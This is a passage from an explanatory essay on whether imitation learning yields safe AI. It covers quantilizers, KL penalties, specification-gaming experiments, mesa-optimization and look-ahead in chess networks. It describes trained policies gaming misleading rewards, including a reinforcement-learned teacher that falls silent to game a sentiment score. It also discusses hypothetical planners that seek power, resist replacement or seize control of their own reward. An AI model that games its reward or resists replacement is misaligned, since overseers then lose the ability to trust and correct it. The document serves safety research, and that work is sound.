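and the divergence is at most ε/w(true). If the system gives the truth a weight of 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the divergence can reach 0.02 nats, which would allow acts the person never performs on about 2% of decisions. Holding them to one in 10,000 would require a threshold of 0.00005, and the system would interrupt people far more often. Nobody can calculate the exact limit in practice, because nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

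Another problem arises if the copies work much faster than people, because the people the system calls in will not have seen most of what has happened. Cohen suggested that they might have time to review only the last 100 or so actions. The system would then imitate someone who keeps losing their memory and has to rely on notes. Cohen withdrew his earlier suggestion that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook.

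### Will someone else get there first?

A safe imitator that arrives too late can't prevent dangerous AI. Another participant in the 2019 discussion argued that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is much harder to achieve than an AI with human-level ability. A reinforcement learner could be dangerous with only a rough idea of human values, enough to expect people to resist it. An imitator has to get those values right, and may also spend effort copying quirks that don't matter.

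Cohen replied that a system trying to take over the world would need much of the same knowledge, because it would need a good model of how people reason and respond. He also assumed the careful developers would have more computing power than the careless ones. If they had f times as much, he estimated that they could run about f copies by the time the careless team succeeded. The true number could be larger, because training usually takes far more computation than running the result. But a tenfold lead would give something like ten copies at first, and Cohen said he was not ready to defend an estimate of the number needed that was low enough to make the plan clearly workable. The copies might earn money to buy computers for running more copies, but a careless team could do the same with its own systems.

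### Can an imitator go on learning?

Cohen's difficulty with the textbook points to a broader objection. People keep learning, and Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that an imitator can copy what someone knows at a given time but not the process by which they learn more.

Byrnes's main example is a program that learns to play the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting from random moves and improving over a million steps. An engineer trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the program's moves as it learns, and then freezes the transformer's weights. Byrnes argues that the transformer may imitate the player at a particular stage but can't keep improving as the program did. The program improved by repeatedly changing its weights, and the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect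 of those changes using only its temporary internal activity. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible algorithm until it found the program's own, but Byrnes thinks a practical search through whole learning algorithms would take far too much computation. Similarly, he expects language models to be good at imitating "Joe today", and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning Joe does during that month.

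Some commenters disagreed. One argued that a model can write notes to itself and build on them later, so it need not do all its learning in one step. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text stripped of all traces of linear algebra, then given linear algebra textbooks to consult. He predicted that it couldn't go beyond what the books contain, because each new sentence depends on concepts the model has never absorbed into its weights, and that its own notes would be no easier for it to understand than the textbooks. The commenter agreed that current models would fail but thought larger ones, or ones with more reinforcement learning, might succeed. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment.

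In an earlier exchange, Byrnes criticized a plan that relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. He argued that a pure imitator without a person's ability to keep learning would be too limited for the plan. If engineers added a separate learning system, he argued, the result would not be a pure imitator, and the argument for its safety would no longer apply. He gave the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by maximizing its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

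The plan's proposer replied that he didn't want to add a different objective. He said better methods might imitate people faithfully over longer periods, including how they learn. He agreed that the system would first need a powerful learning method, but saw no reason in principle why imitation could not then shape that method to match how a person learns.

If he is right, the third premise still holds, but the first becomes harder to assess. The system would be imitating the person someone would become after years of study, perhaps in a field that doesn't yet exist. The proposer himself observed that it isn't clear what would count as a faithful imitation of a human living for 1,000 years, since nobody has lived that long. The defenders are confident because they know how people behave, so their confidence weakens as the imitated person becomes less like anyone they have met.

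### Systems that start as imitators

Cohen and Hutter's argument covers the first stage of training a large language model, in which it imitates human text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows. They place reinforcement learners that plan over the long term in the opposite category, because these are trained to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". A finished language model is somewhere between these categories, and the third premise does not hold for it.

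How much of the imitator's caution remains depends on the reward and on how strongly it acts. Suppose an engineer starts with an exact copy of the driver, π₀, and rewards short trips. To keep the new policy π close to the old one, the engineer also charges a penalty of β minutes for every nat of KL(π ‖ π₀). The best policy is then

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · e^(R(a)/β)

where R(a) is minus the trip time in minutes.

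| Penalty β | Road A | Road B | Square | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 11.0 |
| 10 | 86.7% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 10.7 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 10.1 |
| 1 | 93.5% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 21.1% | 0.0% | 78.9% | 6.8 |

With a penalty of 2, the further training seems successful, since the van saves almost a minute a day and rarely crosses the square. With a penalty of 0.5, it crosses the square on most mornings. The driver's reluctance still has some effect, since a system optimised only for speed would cross every time, but it no longer protects pedestrians.

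The table also shows how reinforcement learning can turn an error in the copy that is too small to notice in the training loss into common behaviour, if the reward favours it. An act with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero under this formula, whatever the reward. But if the copy had given the square a probability of only 0.0001, the van would still cross it on 27% of mornings at the lowest penalty.

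For the same reason, the behaviour of current AI agents does not directly test the argument. If an agent that has undergone reinforcement learning breaks into a computer it was supposed to leave alone, the imitation, the later rewards or both may be the cause. Good behaviour would be just as hard to attribute. Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators restrict long-term planning agents without placing the same rules on imitation learners. A regulator who followed this advice would need to know how developers had trained a system after the imitation stage, because that training can move it from the lenient category to the strict one.

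## Selecting the better part of human behaviour with a quantilizer

In the driver's example, a large enough penalty kept the retrained copy off the pedestrian square, but an engineer who had never thought about the square would not have known how large a penalty to set. Jessica Taylor proposed a method that lets an engineer calculate the worst case without knowing what might go wrong. Her quantilizer, presented at AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop in 2016, ranks the actions a person might take by a score and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction.

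Taylor was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI whose only task is to make money on the stock market. A system that maximizes its profits might cause a crash, because its task doesn't include avoiding one. A quantilizer would be less likely to, because people trying to make money rarely act in ways that crash the market.

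### The definition and its bound

A quantilizer needs a base distribution D(a), which gives the probability of each action, a score U(a), and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It sorts the actions from best to worst, adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches q, and discards the rest. It then divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. An action wholly inside the top fraction ends up with probability D(a)/q. The action on the border gets whatever is left, which is at most D(a)/q, and every other action gets zero. So for every action

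Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is ten times for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10%, and a hundred times for one that picks from the top 1%.

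No other method with the same protection gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a method makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, all the harm might come from that action and push the expected harm over the limit. A quantilizer gets the best score possible without exceeding this cap on any action's probability, because it gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probability runs out.

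The quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe its base distribution is. Nobody can write down a list of safe actions with suitable probabilities, but human behaviour can serve as the base distribution because people rarely do anything catastrophic. At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from everything people might do, so it is a pure imitator. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

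MIRI also mentions the objection that a system aiming only for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. If people would hand the task to a maximizer with probability p, a quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q.

### The driver on a quantilizer's terms

If routes are scored by speed, the square ranks first (6 minutes), followed by road A (10 minutes) and road B (15 minutes). The quantilizer's base distribution is how often the driver takes each route.

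| q | Road A | Road B | Square | Average minutes | Limit on the rise in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% | 11.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 10.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 10.0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 9.6 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.0 | 1,000 |

At q = 0.5, the van never takes road B and crosses the square twice as often as the driver did. At q = 0.01, it crosses on one morning in ten. The harm from crossing always equals the limit, because the road across the square is the fastest and the quantilizer assigns probability to the fastest road first.

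Setting q = 0.8 gives almost all the useful improvement. Lowering q to 0.5 saves another fifth of a second per trip but increases crossings of the square by 60%. An engineer could choose 0.8 for that reason only after recognising that the trips across the square were the worrying ones.

The quantilizer drops Road B whether the driver took it by mistake or to keep the van away from the school. The bound still limits the harm to the school, but only weakly. The driver already passed the school on about 80% of mornings, so passing it every morning raises that harm by a quarter. This does little for someone who didn't want the van to pass the school at all. In general, a limit on how many times larger the harm can get gives little protection where people's ordinary behaviour is already harmful.

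### Long sequences of choices

The limit applies to each choice separately. If a quantilizer makes ten separate choices at q = 0.5, each can double the probability of an action, so a sequence of ten actions can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Suppose a disaster requires ten steps, each of which a person takes with probability 10%. The person completes all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. If every step scores well, the quantilizer completes them about once in 10 million. Over a hundred choices the factor exceeds 10³⁰, so the limit gives no useful protection against disasters that require that many steps.

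The problem arises only when harm depends on a combination of actions. If each crossing of the square does separate harm, the expected harm at q = 0.5 is twice the driver's over the same period, whether that is one morning or ten.

An engineer can avoid the compounding by ranking whole plans. The quantilizer would weight ten-morning plans by how likely the driver is to follow them, then pick from the fastest half. No plan becomes more than twice as likely as it was for the driver, but the improvement shrinks. The van still takes road B on about 10% of mornings and averages 10.5 minutes. Choosing separately each morning under the same overall limit would require q = 0.93 and give an average of 10.7 minutes. Ranking whole plans therefore saves more time under the same limit, but it requires a score and a probability for every plan.

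### When the base is a model of a person

In practice the base would be a trained imitator, so the guarantee would apply to the imitator's behaviour instead of the person's. The previous section described a copy that gave a probability of 0.0001 to driving along the pavement, which the driver never does. If that route took five minutes, it would rank first. A quantilizer using this copy would drive along the pavement on 0.02% of mornings at q = 0.5, on 1% at q = 0.01, and on every morning at q = 0.0001. All three rates are within the guaranteed limit relative to the copy, but they exceed any multiple of the driver's own probability, which is zero.

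Missing information causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, the record left out the outdoor events at the school, and the copy drove past about 160 of the 200 events that the driver avoided. A quantilizer at q = 0.5 drives past nearly all 200.

Taylor also gives a harder case, Sudoku. A person and an AI can both solve the puzzles, but the AI can't use the person's method. If the AI learns to imitate how the person fills in the grid, it will usually get the puzzle wrong, and a quantilizer built on that imitator will too. Suppose the imitator produces a correct grid once in a million attempts. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer succeeds at most once in 10,000. It can succeed every time only if q is one in a million, and then any hidden harm may also grow a millionfold.

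This is the same problem the slow block-stacking robot had. The AI has a good way to solve the puzzle, but it barely appears in the base distribution, so the quantilizer can hardly use it. If the person adapted their method to one the AI could share, as in "meeting halfway" described earlier, the base distribution would include solved puzzles again.

### Is the selection worth the trouble?

The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer adds little to the imitator it is built on. A natural way to build one is to train a language model on human text, ask it how a good person would carry out the task, draw many answers and keep one of the best. A single answer is very unlikely to describe how to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in human text. Selecting more strictly makes both more likely.

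The essay suggests that hard selection could, for example, lead the model to write as a biologist more capable than any who exists, or as a deceptive AI posing as one. Even without selection, it might write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good.

The cost of sampling rises quickly as well. Finding an answer in the top fraction q takes about 1/q attempts. If the quality of the answers follows a bell curve, the returns diminish:

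| Fraction kept | Attempts per answer | Average quality above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 1% | 100 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.4 |

Each row permits ten times the hidden cost of the row above but adds a smaller gain. One commenter suggested training a second model on the selected answers to avoid having to draw many samples. That would be faster, but it would not improve the limit on hidden cost, because ten rounds of keeping the better half and retraining amount to keeping the best 1/1,024 of the original answers.

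The same commenter objected that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems with no human base, not safer than imitators. That is the right comparison when the alternative is a maximizer. At q = 0.5 the driver's quantilizer crosses the square on two mornings in 1,000, while a system that maximizes speed crosses on all of them. The essay's argument still applies to tasks that almost no one can do, where a mild quantilizer fails and a severe one offers almost no guarantee. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation.

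### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. He divides the true value of an action into the score U that the designer wrote down and a hidden part I that the designer left out. The demonstrations are good enough, to degree k, if the hidden part averages at least −k over the expert's behaviour. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

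E_Q[U] − k/q

Carey then considers other assumptions about the hidden part.

| Hidden part of the value | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit | quantilizer |
| Has only a lower limit, −c | imitator, at E_D[U] − k, or maximizer, at max U − c |
| Has no limits | imitator, at E_D[U] − k |

Without an upper limit, the quantilizer loses its guarantee because large hidden benefits in the record can offset large hidden costs. Suppose avoiding the school is worth 45 minutes of driving to the driver, and each crossing of the square does harm equivalent to 9,000 minutes. The driver avoids the school on 20% of mornings, for an average benefit of 9 minutes a day, and crosses the square on 0.1%, for an average harm of 9 minutes a day. The benefit and harm cancel, so k is zero and the driver's behaviour appears to have no hidden cost. A quantilizer at q = 0.5 drops the trips on B and doubles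 the crossings, which raises the average harm to 18 minutes a day and saves one minute of driving.

Counting a hidden cost of 45 minutes for every trip that doesn't take road B restores the guarantee. The driver's hidden cost is then 45 minutes a day and the quantilizer's is 63, which is below the limit of 90. But that limit is so loose that checking it would not have given anyone a reason to avoid the change. Whether quantilizing is safe therefore depends on whether the actions it discards had large unstated benefits, a question that doesn't arise with distribution matching.

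Carey tested the method on three tasks in which the written score was deliberately misleading. In a car-driving task, the score rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged figure scored points for leaning forward instead of travelling. In a pinball game, the score left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. People supplied 901 demonstrations for the driving task, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for pinball.

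In all three tasks, the maximizer exploited the score, and the quantilizers did better than the maximizer by the true measure. The quantilizers improved on plain imitation only on Hopper, where the one at q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator and those with larger q gained little. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey therefore overstates the results in the abstract by claiming that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks.

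The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, yet the method worked best on Hopper. Carey explains that on Hopper the demonstrations with the most forward lean were also among the best by the true measure. A guarantee limits the damage from a bad score, but a quantilizer can beat the imitator only if higher scores go with better behaviour. The quantilizers also had less data to learn from than the imitator, since the best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

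### How a KL penalty differs

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually keep the model close to an imitator with a KL penalty rather than a quantilizer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the resulting policy, which is the same as in the last section and multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by e^(R/β), then rescales them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that Bayes' rule gives the same policy if one treats the imitator as the prior and the reward as evidence.

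Both methods leave impossible actions impossible, but they respond differently to a badly wrong reward. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so exaggerating the score of an action already ranked highest changes nothing. Under a KL penalty, the size of the reward also matters. With a penalty of 10 minutes per nat, the driver's retrained copy crossed the square on 0.2% of mornings. If a software fault credited each crossing with 100 minutes more than a trip on A, the copy would cross on 96% of mornings, while the quantilizer at q = 0.5 would stay at 0.2%.

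A KL limit constrains the average logarithm of the change in probability, while a quantilizer limits how much any action's probability can increase. A policy that always takes an action the imitator takes with probability p has a KL divergence of only ln(1/p) from the imitator. This is 6.9 nats for the square and 13.8 nats for an action with a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer's divergence is at most ln(1/q), which is 0.7 nats at q = 0.5. For that maximum to reach 10 nats, q would have to be about 1/22,000.

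Limiting the total variation distance would be worse than either. With a limit of 0.1, an engineer's system could move ten percentage points of probability from road B to the square, and so cross the square on 10.1% of mornings.

### Why an imitator makes a weak anchor

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty can fail when it is measured against an imitator of a trusted person rather than the person. Training makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(new policy ‖ imitator) small. Together these do not limit KL(new policy ‖ person), because KL divergences do not add up like distances. Suppose the imitator and the new policy both drive on the pavement with probability 0.0001, the person never does, and all three otherwise behave alike. Then KL(person ‖ imitator) is about 0.0001 and KL(new policy ‖ imitator)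 is zero, but KL(new policy ‖ person) is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every policy a computer program could carry out. It gives each program an initial weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person's actions. They show that such an imitator must remain uncertain about what the person would do in new situations, and that a reward maximizer can exploit this uncertainty.

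Suppose the driver's record contains no roadworks. One hypothesis is that the driver always keeps to the usual frequencies. Another is that the driver keeps to them until the first roadworks, then crosses the square every morning. Both fit the record equally well, so no amount of such data changes the odds between them. If the second hypothesis takes ten more bits to write down, its weight stays at 1/1,024 of the first one's.

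Then the roadworks begin. Under the first hypothesis alone, ten crossings in a row would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is a penalty of 69 nats. With the second hypothesis in the mixture, the penalty is about 6.9 nats for ten crossings or a thousand, because once the system has switched to that hypothesis, it can keep behaving unlike the driver with almost no further penalty.

The proof does this for every hypothesis at once. Each has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event E, and then searches for and follows a policy that earns more than a chosen amount v, which can be anything below the maximum. The twin's program needs only a description of the reward, the event and the target, plus some fixed code for the search. So after E there is always a policy that earns more than v and whose total divergence from the imitator, in bits and up to a constant factor, is less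 than

K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the measure of reward, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is the fixed code. The limit does not depend on how long the system acts or how carefully the people in the record behaved.

More demonstrations help very slowly, because only the simplest events stop being new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

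The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within a certain budget. That policy is no threat to a system whose total budget is smaller, and the budget it needs might be large, because describing a real reward and a real search might take a great many bits. In the roadworks example, a quantilizer that ranks whole plans at q = 0.5 would be safe, since the plan of crossing every morning starts with a probability of about 1 in 1,025, which the quantilizer can at most double. A quantilizer that chooses afresh each morning would soon lose this protection. The theorem also assumes that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, which is not plausible for a van but is plausible for a powerful system that could seize control of its own reward.

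### A teacher who stops talking

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator, which no real system is, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. They used Mixtral, an openly available model trained only to predict text, to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second policy to write the teacher's lines. A separate program scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

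The policy's total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation was capped at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. With 20 nats, the policy, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of the 20 nats on the first few silences, after which Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently.

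Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the teachers. The percentages show how often it preferred the first of each pair.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the silences became no rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. The average divergence per token still fell, so the researchers advise developers to consider the total divergence.

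They also doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, and infer that the trained policy was more than 10 nats from human behaviour. Nobody measured this, and Mixtral learned from documents as well as conversations, some of which may well break off or contain blank lines. The experiment is better evidence of how few nats a system needs to stay in a simple pattern once it has entered it. It was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. They acknowledge that the experiment leaves one step of the argument untested, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

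### Using the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help.

Under the last section's two hypotheses about the roadworks, the driver either keeps to the usual frequencies or always switches to B. The lowest probabilities across the two hypotheses are zero for A, 0.2 for B and zero for the square. When the roadworks begin, the system takes B with probability 0.2 and otherwise asks the driver. It never crosses the square, because under one plausible hypothesis the driver never does.

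If the true hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the probability that the person takes it. So a policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the person. The same reasoning would fix the quantilizer, because if it takes an action with at most 1/q times the pessimistic probability, it also takes that action with at most 1/q times the person's probability.

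Earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda showed that requests for help become rare over time. But the ideal version needs far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. Engineers could train several models and take the lowest probability among them, but this would not remove a mistake that all the models share. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every plausible account of the person.

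## Whether an imitator may contain an optimizer of its own

People plan, so any plausible account of a person has to include planning. If the delivery driver compares travel times before choosing a road, a system that predicts the driver well may have to make the same comparison. It would then contain a planner with something like the driver's goals, even though nobody designed it to infer them, and the objection that copying captures only habits would no longer apply. But the planner's goals might differ slightly from the driver's, or it might pursue the same goals without the driver's limits.

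### Why predicting a planner may take a planner

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. When training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. Here, "inner optimizer" also covers an optimizer that is only part of a model.

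Behaviour alone can't show that a system has an inner optimizer. Inverse reinforcement learning can find a reward for any behaviour, even a bottle cap's, just as it found costs of 0, 1.39 and 6.68 for the driver's three roads. Hubinger and colleagues call such a reward a behavioural objective and distinguish it from the objective that an inner optimizer uses in its search, which a system may not have.

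One reason to expect inner optimizers is that a planner can be a compact description of varied behaviour. Suppose each of the three roads has 20 possible travel times, which gives 20³ = 8,000 combinations. A table of the driver's choices needs two probabilities for each combination (the third follows because all three add up to 1), or 16,000 numbers. A soft-optimal planner needs only two numbers, a penalty per minute and a penalty for the square. If the planner fits the driver's choices, training that favours simple models will tend towards it.

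Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point with a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits whenever the model runs, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

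(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². With 20 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, which gives 50.5 bits per situation. A model that does no searching gets 50, so search is hardly worth building. With 200 kinds, the best choice is x = 10, which gives 10 bits per situation, twice what a model gets without search.

Training may still fail to find such a procedure, because it usually improves a model in small steps and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. A limit on running time also favours ready-made rules over search. But Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require a process similar to human judgment, and that a system that can reason about people's planning could probably use the same machinery to plan for itself.

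Two kinds of planner could produce the same imitation. A simulated planner compares the roads as the driver would and outputs the driver's choice, which is what imitation is supposed to achieve. An independent planner has a different aim, such as keeping as many vans as possible on the road, and outputs the driver's choice only because that currently serves its aim. It might stop imitating the driver as soon as something else served its aim better.

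### Imitating a learner

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) shows that an imitator can acquire a procedure for improving its own behaviour. The researchers ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and kept the history of each run, from clumsy early attempts to competent later ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, which is behavioural cloning of an expert that is still learning.

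The researchers then froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks. It improved through its own trial and error, and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. Thinning the histories can reduce the experience needed, because the imitator learns to make in one step the progress that its source made in several. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) warns that overly sparse histories make the learning unstable.

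A delivery firm could do the same with records of new drivers in many towns, each trying several roads before settling on a quick one. A model trained on single mornings would learn only how often new drivers take each road, while one trained on whole histories could learn that drivers return to roads that were quick, and would then do the same in a town outside its training data. Whether it would change roads when roadworks began would depend on whether any recorded driver had faced such a change.

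This is good evidence that cloning can produce behaviour that responds to its consequences, which is part of what separates a goal from a habit. But the source algorithm was built to increase reward, so the imitator got this tendency from its expert rather than developing an aim of its own. The improvement also does not show that the transformer searches through plans, since a learned rule for repeating what worked might be enough to produce it.

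The result is also relevant to Steven Byrnes's argument that an imitator can't copy a long process of learning. It shows that an imitator can copy some learning processes, but the 2025 follow-up notes that histories can run to millions of steps and that the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of their length. Byrnes's example, a program learning Breakout over a million steps, is about that long.

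### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela, the chess program that served as a comparison for Maia, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the network is trained. Leela plays against itself, and its search visits promising moves more often than others. The part of the network that proposes moves, called the policy head, then learns to predict each move's share of those visits. So the policy head is an imitator, and its expert is a search program guided by an earlier version of the network. The training isn't purely imitative, because the same network also learns to predict who will win.

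Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off Leela's external search and asked whether its network had learned to look ahead by itself. Without the search, the network still reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The researchers studied about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each solution has at least three moves, counting both players' turns, so the third move is the solver's second.

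The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. In one test, the researchers replaced one square's activity with activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this in a middle layer for the square where the third move would end lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. The same replacement on the most important other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move ends, would have reduced 50% only to about 37%.

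In another test, they removed a single connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million connections of this kind, yet in more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this one had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier could also identify the best third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

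Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which Leela was likely to look ahead, and they do not claim that it does so in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

Copying how often a search visits each move therefore taught the network part of what the search does, not just surface patterns. The studies provide less evidence about goals, because they looked for representations of future moves and did not identify an objective that the network uses to choose between them. They also did not test whether the network would use its look-ahead for anything except choosing chess moves.

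A network that looks ahead may also fail to act on what it finds. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. The tests of look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, though some effects were smaller. In 97% of these puzzles, the part of the network that predicts the winner rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after Leela's move.

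Most of the abandoned solutions began with a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe play. Adjusting the network's activity to counter this preference led it to solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed.

Leela's network seems to make these mistakes because it learned a general preference for safe moves, which usually agrees with the search but can override the network's own look-ahead. It did not copy the mistakes from its expert, since the search would have put almost all its visits on the right move. An imitator can thus learn part of a goal-directed procedure and also develop what looks like a habit that its expert doesn't have.

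Sandmann and colleagues also cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, so these findings show that training can produce planning, but not that imitation does.

### A nearly right planner

In 2019 David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a good imitator of people might be dangerous because it learns to plan. His argument has three steps:

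1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations will approximate the process behind human decisions, which includes planning.
2. It will not learn exactly the right process.
3. It may therefore plan for the wrong things, and such a planner would probably seek things that are useful for almost any aim, such as power.

His example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead, or who sees a limit to how good an outcome can be. The imitator might learn the planning without the limit.

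Suppose the driver could spend an hour applying for a permit to cross the pedestrian square, which would save four minutes every morning afterwards. A driver who looks one week ahead counts 20 minutes saved and doesn't bother. A planner that looks one working year ahead counts 1,000 minutes saved and applies. Both choose the same road each morning, because today's road doesn't affect tomorrow's. But the planner's longer view might also give it a reason to stop the firm from replacing it, which the driver would never have considered.

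Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would distinguish human planning from unlimited planning. If the permit had been available throughout the 250 recorded mornings, the long-term planner would have applied almost at once. Even if it had a 1% chance of putting off the application each morning, the chance of it doing so on all 250 would be 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. To make up for that, its description would have to be about 1,660 bits shorter than the short-term planner's. Similarly, no person has ever acted on a plan to take over the world just to make sure a task succeeds, so human data are strong evidence against a planner that would.

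The reply is less decisive if the permit scheme starts after the recording ends, because both planners then fit the recorded road choices equally well. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator has to fit all its data. A model in which people plan optimally in a few special situations and like people in the rest is more complicated than one in which they always plan like people. This argument works well for a system trained on many kinds of human behaviour, since the driver's limited foresight would also show in how they save money or look after the van, but it offers little protection if the record contains only road choices.

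They also consider whether a system might confuse two explanations because a small change would turn one into the other. They say this version shouldn't be attributed to Krueger, though it is close to his second step. They answer that training scores an explanation by how well it fits the data, so if a small change would improve the fit, an advanced training method will probably make that change.

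That answer applies only to the fully trained system, which might pass through a dangerous stage during training. A neural network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits and shortcuts of human planning. Keeping the system disconnected from the outside world until training is complete would reduce this danger, but that isn't possible for a system that keeps learning while in use.

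Krueger himself was uncertain how much the problem matters. He noted that errors in the copied process might be fairly harmless, and that engineers could restrict the models so they don't plan. He also pointed out that people may have information the imitator lacks, in which case the simplest explanation of their decisions might look very different.

### Simulating a plan and carrying it out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued more generally in 2023 that if a system can simulate a person doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out how to reach a goal), it has "the ability to do math and means-end reasoning" somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument for danger by adding that the reasoning part would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and would therefore control them.

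They first object that people are good at means-end reasoning but rather lazy about it, so predicting it doesn't require an imitator to have a part that looks for the best possible use of all available resources.

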